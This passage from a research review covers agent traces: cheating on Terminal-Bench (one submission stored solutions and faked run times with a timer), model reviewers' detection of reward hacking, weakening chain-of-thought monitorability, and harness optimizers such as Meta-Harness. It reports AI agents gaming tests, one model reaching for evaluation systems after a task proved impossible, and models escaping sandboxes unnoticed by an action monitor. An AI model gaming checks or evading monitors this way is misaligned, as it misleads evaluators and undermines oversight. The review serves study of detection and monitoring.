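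| ForgeCode | Downloaded solutions and put them in the agent's instruction file | None reported | Affected runs rescored to zero |

The first incident looks like an honest mistake. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OpenBlock had set a 30-minute limit for every task, although most tasks allowed five minutes. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three. The maintainers accepted that OpenBlock had acted in good faith, and OB-1 regained first place after a run with the correct limits.

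The second incident is harder to explain that way. *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) describes the contents of an OB-1 software package from when the agent held first place. Monk Z makes a competing agent, but the maintainers have confirmed the paper's central finding that OB-1 contained stored solutions.

The package held 48 files, each a complete trace of a successful run on one benchmark task. OpenBlock had recorded them between 24 February and 6 March 2026, and the submission appeared on the leaderboard on 7 March. A disguised setting gave the harness the name of the current task. The harness then added an instruction for the model to read the matching trace first and use it as guidance, and reduced the amount of reasoning requested from the model. The package also included eight guides to particular kinds of task, some with working solutions.

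An agent that already has the answer finishes suspiciously fast, so the harness also contained a timer. It waited until the total time reached a random multiple, between 0.8 and 1.5, of the recorded run's length. A task that took ten minutes in the recording would appear to take between 8 and 15, so neither the score nor the running time would look odd.

Monk Z discovered all this by unpacking the software. A complete trace of a leaderboard run should also have exposed it, because the model had to open the recorded file with an ordinary tool call. One of the bundled recordings contains the model's remark "I have the reference trajectory and the skill guidance", so the model had probably consulted an earlier recording while producing that one. OB-1's answer key was itself a set of execution traces of the kind developers routinely keep for debugging.

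ForgeCode falls between cheating and reward hacking. Its harness has the agent start each task by writing itself an instruction file, and in several runs the agent filled this file with a solution from the internet. The developer designed this step, but the agent downloaded the solutions during the runs. The maintainers list the case under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking. In a March 2026 post, before the rescoring, ForgeCode attributed its 78.4% score to fixes for seven kinds of failure and said the work generalized across models.

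After these incidents, Terminal-Bench tightened its rules. Submitters must provide a trace for every passing run. A model-based judge reviews every trace, and submitters can contest its findings. A run with reward hacking scores zero. If a submission involves cheating, the maintainers remove it immediately and decide on any resubmission case by case. They also promised to publish the judge so that teams can check their runs before uploading them.

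These rules would catch cheating that the trace records accurately. But a developer whose harness writes the trace could leave out the call that opens the answer file. Such a developer could also test traces against a published judge. Because the judge reads only passing runs, it can correct scores that are too high but never finds the kind of fault that Kirgis and colleagues uncovered in τ-Bench.

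### Repairing the benchmark

Terminal-Bench had that kind of fault as well. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 with automated checks and a model-based judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that nine tasks relied on something from the internet that had changed since the benchmark's release, and that eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

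With the tasks repaired, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order). The faulty version was therefore usually good enough for choosing the better of two agents, but it was a poor measure of how much either could do.

Even on the repaired tasks, a score can reflect the test conditions. When Buchanan and colleagues ran the same OpenAI model in a different harness, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. The second harness was slower, and the gap closed when they allowed more time per task, so the lower score partly reflected the time limit.

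Many misleading scores come from faulty tasks and open loopholes. Kirgis and colleagues accept that better benchmarks could in theory replace reading traces, but they doubt that any designer can foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer. NIST adds in its guidance on cheating that each way of closing a loophole has drawbacks, so no single fix suits every benchmark.

The later versions of Terminal-Bench are a fair test of the idea because the maintainers built them carefully. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, they had experts review every task and ran agents that deliberately tried to cheat. They moved the grader into a separate container, a sealed-off software environment, so that an agent can't tamper with it during a run. They also told agents not to look for solutions online, which they call "surprisingly effective". They store the finished work from each run so that, after repairing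 a grader, they can regrade old runs without repeating them.

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench still needed repairs. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public. Users reported some of the faults, and the maintainers found others in their own leaderboard runs. Better construction clearly removed some routes to a false score, including the open grader, but the maintainers still had to examine what happened when agents attempted the tasks.

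## How reliably reviewers find misconduct in traces

Terminal-Bench's maintainers and AISI both rely on model-based reviewers to find cheating in traces, so their results depend on how often those reviewers are right.

A reviewer may have to decide whether an agent gamed a run, find the step where it did so, and explain what happened. For the special-cased date parser, a reviewer could make the decision by just writing "suspicious". To locate the gaming, the reviewer must point to the edit in entry 4. To explain it well, the reviewer must also say that the program contains the tested date and still rejects 29 February 2032, which anyone can confirm by running it.

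Models can already write explanations of this kind. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a research agent built benchmarks and a model reviewed them. In one case the agent cited a textbook chapter as a source. The reviewer pointed out that the saved file was an exact copy of a university home page, and gave the file's hash and size. The agent and the reviewer in this case both used the same model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

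### Locating the step where a run failed

Most research on locating errors deals with unintentional failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of traces in which the reviewer names exactly that step. In systems with several agents, researchers also measure agent accuracy, which only requires naming the agent responsible. An agent may act many times in one run, so a reviewer can name the right agent and still be many steps away from the error.

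Early results were poor. Who&When is a collection of failure logs from multi-agent systems. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of the three methods first tried on it found the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Long-context models also did badly on TRAIL, a set of traces in which people had marked the errors.

The step that caused a failure is hard to identify partly because it is hard to define. If an agent misreads a file at step 12, makes a faulty edit at step 15 and ignores a warning at step 16, deciding which of these caused the failure means judging what would have happened without each one. *DeFA* (2026) reports how often its method picks the exact step marked as the cause, and also how often it comes within one or three steps of it. For a person checking a trace of a thousand steps, an answer three steps off is nearly as useful as an exact one. Some traces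 in Who&When Pro, the newer benchmark that *DeFA* also uses, have several acceptable answers.

Test results also depend on what information the reviewer is given. Someone investigating a real failure often doesn't know the correct answer to the task, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, so recent studies withhold it from the reviewer. In some benchmarks, researchers create failures by inserting errors, and the files may record where. *BLADE* (2026) removes these records before testing so that a method can't score well by reading them.

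A gamed run is harder to diagnose than a failed one because it has passed, so the reviewer has no sign from the score that there is an error to look for. In October 2026, Li and colleagues introduced HackBench, a benchmark for locating gaming in the work of research agents, and concluded that current agents could not locate it well enough.

Better records would help with some of these cases, as the transfer records did in Shah and Kathrotia's fault experiment. But extra fields can't identify a faulty step when the edit looks ordinary and only its meaning is wrong.

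### Recognizing gaming in 517 coding sessions

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested the simpler decision of whether a run contains gaming at all. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 coding sessions, 268 with gaming and 249 without. The gaming is of 54 types, such as altering tests, adding code for particular test cases, and changing a time limit instead of speeding up a program.

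Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to let the gaming emerge gradually and to make the clean sessions hard to recognize as clean. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81%. They mostly agreed on which ones contained gaming, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Six models reviewed the sessions one at a time and in mixed groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with a "detection rate" of 45% on single sessions and 63% in groups. A reviewer with several sessions can notice that one handles its tests differently from the others. The models also did better when a larger share of the group was clean.

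The two percentages are easy to misread. Deshpande and colleagues sometimes describe the 63% as the share of hacks the model found, but by their own definition it is a macro F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 for gamed sessions with the F1 for clean ones, so a reviewer that cleared all 517 sessions would still score about 33%. A reviewer that never raised a false alarm would reach 45% by catching one gamed session in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed somewhat like this. All its flags on single sessions were correct, but it missed most of the gaming.

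Reviewers could correctly flag a session without identifying the type of gaming. GPT-5.2 scored 61% for naming the type in the sessions it had correctly flagged. Across models, scores for naming the type ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical tricks such as altered tests, but only from 0 to 0.4 where the reviewer had to understand the purpose of the work, for instance when an agent used leaked information or misused a tool.

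Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of each model's reviews to find out why the model missed cases. Reviewers often cleared a session because the user had accepted the result without noticing the gaming. They also trusted agents that were open about a shortcut and excused some gaming as poor engineering. In the better reviews, they quoted the suspicious code, worked out its effect and compared it with an honest solution.

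Asking several models for a verdict may not help much. The three best reviewers agreed on 90.9% of sessions, and two runs of the same model agreed about as often, so a second model adds little more than running the first one again. All six models date from January 2026 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. A single model invented the sessions, so they may be easier or harder to judge than real gaming.

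### What visible reasoning adds

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass the tests in command-line tasks without solving the tasks as intended. The models' runs produced 3,632 successful hacks on 331 tasks. GPT-5.4 then read the traces of these hacks and of 2,352 honest runs, and gave each trace a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

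Bercovich and colleagues set the score's threshold so that 5% of the honest runs would count as suspicious, then measured recall, the share of hacks that scored above it. Recall was 0.82 with the full trace, 0.62 after a model had rewritten the agents' messages to remove mentions of hacking, and 0.44 with only the commands and their results.

The drop from 0.82 to 0.44 exaggerates the contribution of the reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) notes that the full traces also contained the prompt that told the agent to hack, which Bercovich and colleagues had removed from the other two versions. The drop from 0.62 to 0.44 is a fairer comparison, but it understates the contribution because the rewriting also removed any open admissions by the agent. The contribution in these runs probably lies between 18 and 38 percentage points.

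Reviewers may find misconduct less reliably in ordinary use than when an agent has been told to hack. Such an agent has no reason to hide the hacking, while the models in AISI's tests often cheated without mentioning it.

Without the reasoning, a reviewer who can tolerate few false alarms would miss more than half the hacks. The loss looks minor by another common measure, the AUC, which fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run.

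Belenky and colleagues hoped to replace the expensive judge with a small detector that recognizes gaming from behaviour. They trained a network of 14 million parameters to represent each trace as a point on a sphere, and to place traces with the same labels, such as "hacked" or "rewarded", close together and traces with different labels far apart. A simple statistical model then uses a trace's position to estimate how likely it is to be a hack.

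On 442 traces from tasks it had not trained on, the detector caught 91% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. The detector had the advantage of training on traces from the same three models and the same collection. On a larger set, which included traces from agents that were told to hack but didn't, it caught 83%.

But the detector depended on the agents' written reasoning. Without it, recall on the larger set fell to 9%. A version trained from the start on commands and results alone reached 23%, well below GPT-5.4's 44% on similar material. Running both versions together added little. In a sample with 167 hacks, the action-only version found seven that the other had missed but raised 43 extra false alarms. Actions contain evidence of gaming, but a reviewer needs to understand the task well to use it.

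### What a flag is worth when misconduct is rare

About 61% of the traces in the *Terminal Wrench* test were hacks. At a recall of 0.82 and a false positive rate of 5%, about 96% of the reviewer's flags on such a set are correct. Real misconduct is usually much rarer. For example, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed about 1% of its SWE-bench tasks by gaming.

The share of flags that are right depends on the recall r, the false positive rate f and the share p of traces that contain misconduct:

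share right = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a reviewer goes through 10,000 traces, of which 100 (1%) contain misconduct. At a false positive rate of 5%, the reviewer wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 good traces, however many of the bad ones they find.

| Material the reviewer reads | Recall | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Bad traces missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
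| Full trace | 0.82 | 82 | 495 | 14% | 18 |
| Rewritten reasoning | 0.62 | 62 | 495 | 11% | 38 |
| Actions and results only | 0.44 | 44 | 495 | 8% | 56 |

The reviewer is still useful in the first row. A person who checks the 577 flagged traces will find 82 of the 100 bad ones without reading the other 9,423. But anyone who acts on the flags without checking them, for instance by penalizing flagged runs in training, would punish an honest run about six times out of seven.

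Raising recall can't solve this. Even if a reviewer found all 100 bad traces, only 17% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at a recall of 0.82, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. Measuring a rate that low takes a large set of traces known to be clean. With 200 clean traces, an evaluator would expect fewer than two false alarms at that rate, too few to tell a good rate from a mediocre one.

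AISI revised its cheating reviewer several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cases of cheating that staff had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the reviewer's counts as lower bounds, which is reasonable as long as few of the remaining flags are false.

### Reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

Around the end of 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described reading a model's visible reasoning as potentially far more effective than checking its actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warned that this advantage might not last if training changed or models grew further.

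A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let reviewers catch an agent's misconduct are measurably weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on an AISI study, AISI had models solve mathematics problems without any written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If so, a short or empty reasoning record no longer implies that a model did little thinking.

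Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning contains when instructed to, although they still struggle to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of both changes. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without visible reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

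This would make the problem hard to avoid, since better text prediction is one of developers' main aims. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra, reports that OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline in that model to its architecture or to training pressure on its reasoning. The commentary accepts that greater capability explains a large part of the decline, but argues that if capability explains all of it, reviewers may lose this evidence within a year unless somebody finds a way to restore it.

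*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers track the problem publicly. It assigns an indicator to each of five conditions that must all hold for the monitoring of reasoning to work. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. An outsider could then tell whether harm is missed because the reviewer is weak or because the reasoning no longer contains the evidence.

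Traces still have some value despite the decline. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that AI systems left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and in logs during recent incidents, some of which involved hacking other companies. Rein thinks current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

### Records that don't depend on the model

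A trace includes reasoning only if the model writes it and the provider passes it on. Actions can be recorded without the model's cooperation, because a command has to go through the harness or the operating system to have any effect, and either can log it. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every entry because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

An independent record can also alert people who aren't reading the trace. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert there. AISI reports no damage and no leak.

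A reviewer with a complete record of actions still has to understand it. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, 凤凰网 reports. The share was below 15% for earlier models.

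These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, and AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. But it missed many escapes from the weakest sandbox despite having a record of everything the model did, which is a reason not to rely on action records alone.

Reviewers miss some misconduct because the logs omit information they need. Shah and Kathrotia report that existing agent logs, when replayed through a program that checks rules about the order of events, rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. The program couldn't tell whether permission had come before an action, so it could only flag risky types of action. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the records identified mouse clicks by the number of a page element and omitted the text on the button,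 so the rules that select actions for review missed two harmful clicks. Developers can fix gaps like these by recording more, though that won't capture reasoning the model never wrote.

### The cost of reading

Belenky and colleagues estimate that a GPT-5.4 judge costs about one cent for a trace of 10,000 tokens (word fragments). Their small detector costs roughly a ten-thousandth of that. At the judge's rate, reading all 2.5 billion tokens in Kapoor and colleagues' collection once would cost about $2,500, compared with the $40,000 they spent on the runs. Cost is seldom a good reason not to read the traces of a finished evaluation once.

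Monitoring an agent while it works takes more reading than reviewing the finished trace, because the reviewer has to reread earlier events to judge each new action. If it rereads everything, a run of n steps of equal length requires n(n + 1)/2 step-readings, which for 1,000 steps is 500,500, compared with 1,000 for one reading at the end. Zhang and colleagues reduce the reading by giving the reviewer only a fixed number of recent records, shortening long tool outputs, and using rules to select the actions worth checking. The reviewer always receives the task description, so it can still see early instructions.

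Selection saved tokens and halved the false positive rate in the test, from 11.8% to 5.9%, but it caught fewer unsafe runs. If 1% of runs involved misconduct, about 11% of the selective method's flags would be correct, compared with 6.5% for the full audit. A team with limited time to check flags might therefore prefer the selective method even if tokens were free.

Of the ten unsafe runs that only the full audit caught, the selection rules missed five. In the other five, the reviewer examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Before tuning, the method found only 37% of the unsafe runs. A language model then revised the rules and the reviewer's instructions over five rounds, using examples of earlier mistakes. Recall reached 95% on the runs used for tuning, about 22 percentage points higher than on the unseen tasks in the final test.

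## How optimizers use traces to improve agents

Optimizers improve agents much as Zhang and colleagues tuned their reviewer, but optimizers can rewrite the whole harness. Developers have long done this by hand. Coding agents became good enough to do it around early 2026. Lee and colleagues published Meta-Harness that March, and several later studies have rerun it or used it for comparison.

### The Meta-Harness loop

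In Meta-Harness the model M stays fixed and only the harness H changes. Running M inside H on a task x produces a trace τ, which the grader turns into a reward r(τ, x). The optimizer looks for the harness with the highest expected reward:

H* = argmax_H E[r(τ, x)], with x ~ X and τ ~ p_M(H, x)

X is the distribution of tasks the agent should handle. The term p_M(H, x) is the distribution of traces that M produces inside H on task x. Nobody can compute this expectation directly, so Meta-Harness estimates it from scores on the search set:

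1. An evaluation program runs a few starting harnesses on the search set and stores each one's code, scores and traces in a folder.
2. A coding agent (Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6) searches the folders, works out why earlier harnesses failed, and writes new ones.
3. A quick test rejects code that doesn't run.
4. The evaluation program scores the remaining harnesses and stores their folders beside the old ones.
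5. The loop returns to step 2. A typical search has 20 rounds and produces about 60 harnesses.

At the end, the researchers test the best harnesses on held-out tasks. There may be several, since one harness can be more accurate and another cheaper to run.

The Meta-Harness optimizer is a coding agent that chooses what to read and which earlier harness to build on. It has to read selectively because one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than a model can take in at once. Earlier methods gave the optimizer at most about 30,000 tokens per step, usually scores, short comments or the latest version of a prompt. In its most demanding search, the Meta-Harness optimizer read a median of 82 files per round, of which 41% were code from earlier harnesses, 40% were traces and only 6% were score files.

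### What a trace adds to a score

That search used Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line tasks, both to guide the optimizer and to score the result. It started from Terminus-KIRA, an existing harness that passed 64.4% of the tasks.

One task involved setting up a web server for a git repository. The scores showed only that some runs had failed. The optimizer found in the traces that the agent had effectively solved the task and then spent another 30 to 60 steps checking its work. It attributed this to the way the harness ended a run. When the agent declared the task complete, the harness showed it a checklist and set a flag. A second declaration would end the run only if the flag was still set, and any command in between cleared it. An agent that carried out the checks therefore got the same checklist again the next time it declared the task complete, and could repeat this cycle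 until it ran out of time.

An agent that never found a solution would have received the same score but needed a different fix. The trace made it possible to target the repair at two specific lines of code.

However, the score was still below the starting 64.4% after the optimizer deleted the two lines that cleared the flag. Its first two attempts had done worse, at 58.9% and 57.8%. Each had combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. The optimizer noticed the shared prompt and concluded that agents were deleting things they still needed. When it restored the old prompt and kept the fixes, the score rose to 63.3%. Only the seventh attempt beat the starting harness. It left the existing procedures alone and gave the agent a list of the installed languages, tools and files before its first step. The resulting harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7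 of the 89 tasks.

Results from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) help explain why a plausible diagnosis can lead to a bad edit. The optimizer had to predict which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% went from failing to passing, and it predicted 51.4% of all the tasks that did so, both about five times the rate for random guesses. Of the tasks it expected to break, 11.8% did, and it predicted 11.1% of all the tasks that broke, both only about twice the random rate. A failed run's trace usually contains the failure, but a successful run's trace doesn't show which parts of the harness the success depended on.

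The same difficulty appeared in *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a system that gives coding agents controlled access to traces and evaluations. In two of three searches on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the optimizer found a bug in the code that interprets the model's tool calls, which had caused 11 of the original agent's 41 crashes. One of those searches produced an agent with only 27 crashes, but it passed 27 tasks, the same number as the original, because other changes made it fail tasks that the original had passed. The third search never fixed the bug, and its agent passed 33 tasks.

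### Full traces or summaries

Reading traces takes time and tokens, and an optimizer might do as well with a good summary. Lee and colleagues tested this on text classification, where the model sorts texts into categories such as diseases or criminal charges. The optimizer could always read the earlier harnesses' code and scores. In one condition it also received summaries written by a language model, and in another it received the full traces.

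| Available besides code and scores | Accuracy of the median harness | Accuracy of the best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With full traces, even the median harness was better than the best from either other condition. Summaries hardly changed the median but lowered the best result.

A later table in the paper lists the 50.0 and 56.7 as search-set accuracy. The optimizer had read traces from the same examples that produced these scores. It may have learned to classify texts better in general or only to classify those examples, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

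*MoMHa* (2026) reports a similar comparison with the same limitation. The best accuracy found during the search was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with added summaries and 57.0% with full traces. The paper's explanation is that a summary hides which of several model calls caused a failure, so the optimizer rewrites broadly and risks breaking something else. In the date-parser example, a summary might accurately state that the agent had trouble with some valid dates but omit the detail the optimizer needs, which is the faulty month table.

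Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, came to the same view while building an optimizer for business tasks. They first converted the traces from JSON, a structured data format, into more readable text, but this sometimes removed details that mattered for understanding a failure. The optimizer did better with the raw JSON, though they offer this as a lesson from development and give no figures. They also found that showing the optimizer successful runs by a stronger model didn't consistently help.

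Two other studies tested optimizers without full traces. In *EMHO* (2026), which covers agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings, performance on the search set fell when the optimizer lacked the traces, and also when it lacked the history of earlier edits. *AT-AT* (2026) optimized the tools of customer service agents. A version with only a digest of the traces lost the gains on airline and telecom tasks, but it also lacked an instruction to look for changes that generalize, so either omission could be responsible.

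These results are evidence against replacing traces with summaries, but an optimizer can use both. Lin and colleagues had one agent write a report on each task and an overview of all the reports. The optimizer started with the overview and could open the original traces to check claims. This approach seems sensible for records of this size, though they didn't measure how much the raw traces helped beyond the reports.

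### Results on new tasks and models

The original Meta-Harness study also tested the text classifier its optimizer chose on unseen examples from the three datasets used in the search. The classifier averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a hand-designed harness that collects lessons from earlier examples. It scored higher than ACE on identifying criminal charges in LawBench (45% vs. 29%) and on diagnosing diseases from symptoms (86.8% vs. 77.8%), but lower on a chemistry dataset (14% vs. 16%).

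The harness behind these results lists all the possible categories, shows the model one relevant example of each, and then places similar examples from different categories side by side. Lee and colleagues found that this method also works on other data. Across nine further datasets, including news topics, customer requests to a bank and hate speech, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 69.6% for a plain prompt with 32 examples.

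In a separate search, the optimizer designed a harness that finds worked solutions to show a model before it attempts a hard mathematics problem. On 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the harness raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 4.7 points compared with showing them no worked solutions, but by only 1.3 points compared with an ordinary keyword search for solutions. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held-out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness. Without that model, the average gain over no worked solutions is about 5.1 points, so the result doesn't depend on it.

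These tests are good evidence that the optimizer found techniques that work beyond the search set. They don't show that it needed the traces to find them, because Lee and colleagues compared harnesses designed with traces to those from the scores-only and summary conditions on the search set, but didn't report the same comparison on new datasets.

Other studies obtained very different results on held-out tasks. Yang and colleagues kept 60% of their tasks for the final test. Their optimizer learned from failed runs by small, cheap models. The best of these models, Gemma 4 26B, improved from 31.4% to 80.2% on average over seven business tasks. This was close to the 89.7% that the much more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in a generic harness. For a task that required reviewing budget requests, the optimizer gave the agent a step-by-step procedure, removed tools it didn't need, and blocked it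 from sending the same message twice. These changes raised accuracy from 75.0% to 98.3%.

Much of this success depended on repeated workflows, since a procedure learned from one budget request helps with the next if both follow the same steps. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of workflows in a task, accuracy with the optimized harness fell from 89.1% for the most uniform version to 68.0% for the most varied.

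By contrast, *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports essentially no benefit from two runs of Meta-Harness on GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. On 112 held-out scenarios, the resulting harnesses scored 51.5% and 51.2%, while the agent both runs started from scored 51.5%. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Scores also varied by several points between executions, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. The competing method also learns from traces, and its two harnesses scored 60.7% and 58.6%. Access to full traces evidently isn't enough to ensure improvement, since two optimizers that have it can end up nine points apart.

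### Optimizers that rarely opened the traces

In August 2026, *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) gave a reason to doubt that optimizers need detailed traces at all. The benchmark measures how well a model can improve another agent's harness. The optimizer receives traces and results for one group of cases, only an average score for a second group, and nothing for the test cases. Its result is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves on the test cases:

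g = (s_new − s_seed) / (1 − s_seed)

Here s_seed is the score of the starting harness and s_new is the score of the optimizer's final choice. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the starting harness scored 0.341. The best optimizer's gain of 0.63 corresponds to a score of about 0.76.

In 111 runs across four kinds of task, optimizers asked for detailed sections of a trace only 16 times, in seven of the runs. Most relied on short summaries of how each case had scored. On every task, runs that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less, with rank correlations between −0.31 and −0.64. Runs that experimented with more parts of the harness tended to gain more, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.88.

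The optimizers chose how much to read, and one that was making no progress may have read more because it was stuck, so these results don't show that reading harms an optimizer. The measure is also a share of all actions, so an optimizer that makes many edits gets a lower figure even if it reads just as much. "Evaluation output" includes the short summaries as well as the traces. Seven runs are also too few to show what thorough trace reading would do. Ursekar and colleagues suggest only that, for these tasks, the summaries may have located the failures well enough that full traces weren't worth the extra reading.

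The starting harnesses may be part of the reason, because they were deliberately simple. The one for OfficeQA had about 130 lines of code, three tools and a limit of 24 turns. Replacing it with a standard coding harness raised the score from 0.341 to as much as 0.734 without any optimization. An optimizer can find much of that improvement from general knowledge of how to build agents. For example, the optimizer changed the turn limit in 17 of the 20 main OfficeQA runs. On Terminal-Bench, Meta-Harness started from a strong harness whose remaining faults were specific, such as the flag that kept clearing. If this explanation is right, traces become more valuable as the obvious improvements run out, but neither study tested that.

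### What the gains consist of

An agent's score can rise because it succeeds more often on tasks it already solved some of the time, or because it solves tasks it never solved before. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) call the first elicitation and the second expansion. In October 2026, they reported on reruns of Meta-Harness that were designed to distinguish the two, with Claude Opus 5 as the optimizer.

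They used pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts:

pass@k = (1/T) Σᵢ [1 − C(nᵢ − cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)]

The symbols mean the same as in pass^k, the τ-Bench measure, but pass@k requires only one of the k attempts to succeed, while pass^k requires all of them to. If an agent solves a task in one of 64 recorded attempts, the task adds 1/64 of a point to the sum for k = 1 and a full point for k = 64. A gain that is large at k = 1 and small at k = 64 therefore comes mostly from elicitation.

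On 100 LawBench tasks, the gain had this pattern. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are a smaller and a larger open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Model and harness | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original harness | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimized harness | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original harness | 28.0% | 60% |

With the optimized harness, the smaller model scored 16 points higher than the larger one with one attempt, but 4 points lower with 64. The smaller model gained 25.1 points over its score with the original harness, and 21.0 of those points came from 49 tasks it could solve with either harness. Seven newly solved tasks added 4.6 points, and four tasks it no longer solved took away 0.5.

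Elicitation is what many users want. A company that runs an agent once on each customer request benefits if the agent succeeds 44% of the time instead of 19%. But the higher score doesn't show that the agent can handle harder cases. On difficult questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% at least once in 128 attempts with the original harness. With the optimized harnesses it solved between 70.7% and 73.2%, while a larger model with the original harness solved 78.0%. Even when Kim, Seo and colleagues gave the optimizer more hard questions to learn from, the share solved in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%.

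Expansion did occur where a better harness could bring in new information. One HotpotQA question depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness restated the question in its second search, and none of its 128 attempts retrieved the article about the producer, George Litto, as a result. The optimized harness based its second query on the results of the first. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

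Part of what the optimizer learned on LawBench was a convention of the dataset. A case can involve several criminal charges, and the optimized harness had a prompt that let the model give several labels separated by semicolons. The harness used this prompt whenever a dataset had at least 30 short labels. Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank, meets that condition but requires exactly one label per message. When a customer wrote that they needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model answered both "order_physical_card" and "country_support". Only the second was correct, so the answer counted as wrong. Given four attempts at each message, the model found the right label for 79.3% of them with the optimized harness and 89.7% with the original.

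## Why repeated feedback leads to overfitting

A result is overfitted when it works better on the cases used to find it than on new cases of the same kind. Optimizers are prone to overfitting because they reuse the same search set, and each new harness depends on the scores and traces of earlier ones. Standard statistical tests don't account for this because they assume that the analyst chose what to test before seeing any data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of such reuse. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) summarizes the main result, that limiting how much earlier steps reveal about the data also limits the bias in later steps.

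### Picking the best of many candidates

A score can mislead even if the optimizer learns nothing. Suppose an optimizer has written k equally good harnesses. Their scores still differ by luck, so the harness with the highest score has usually been lucky. On average, its score exceeds its true pass rate by at most about

σ√(2 ln k)

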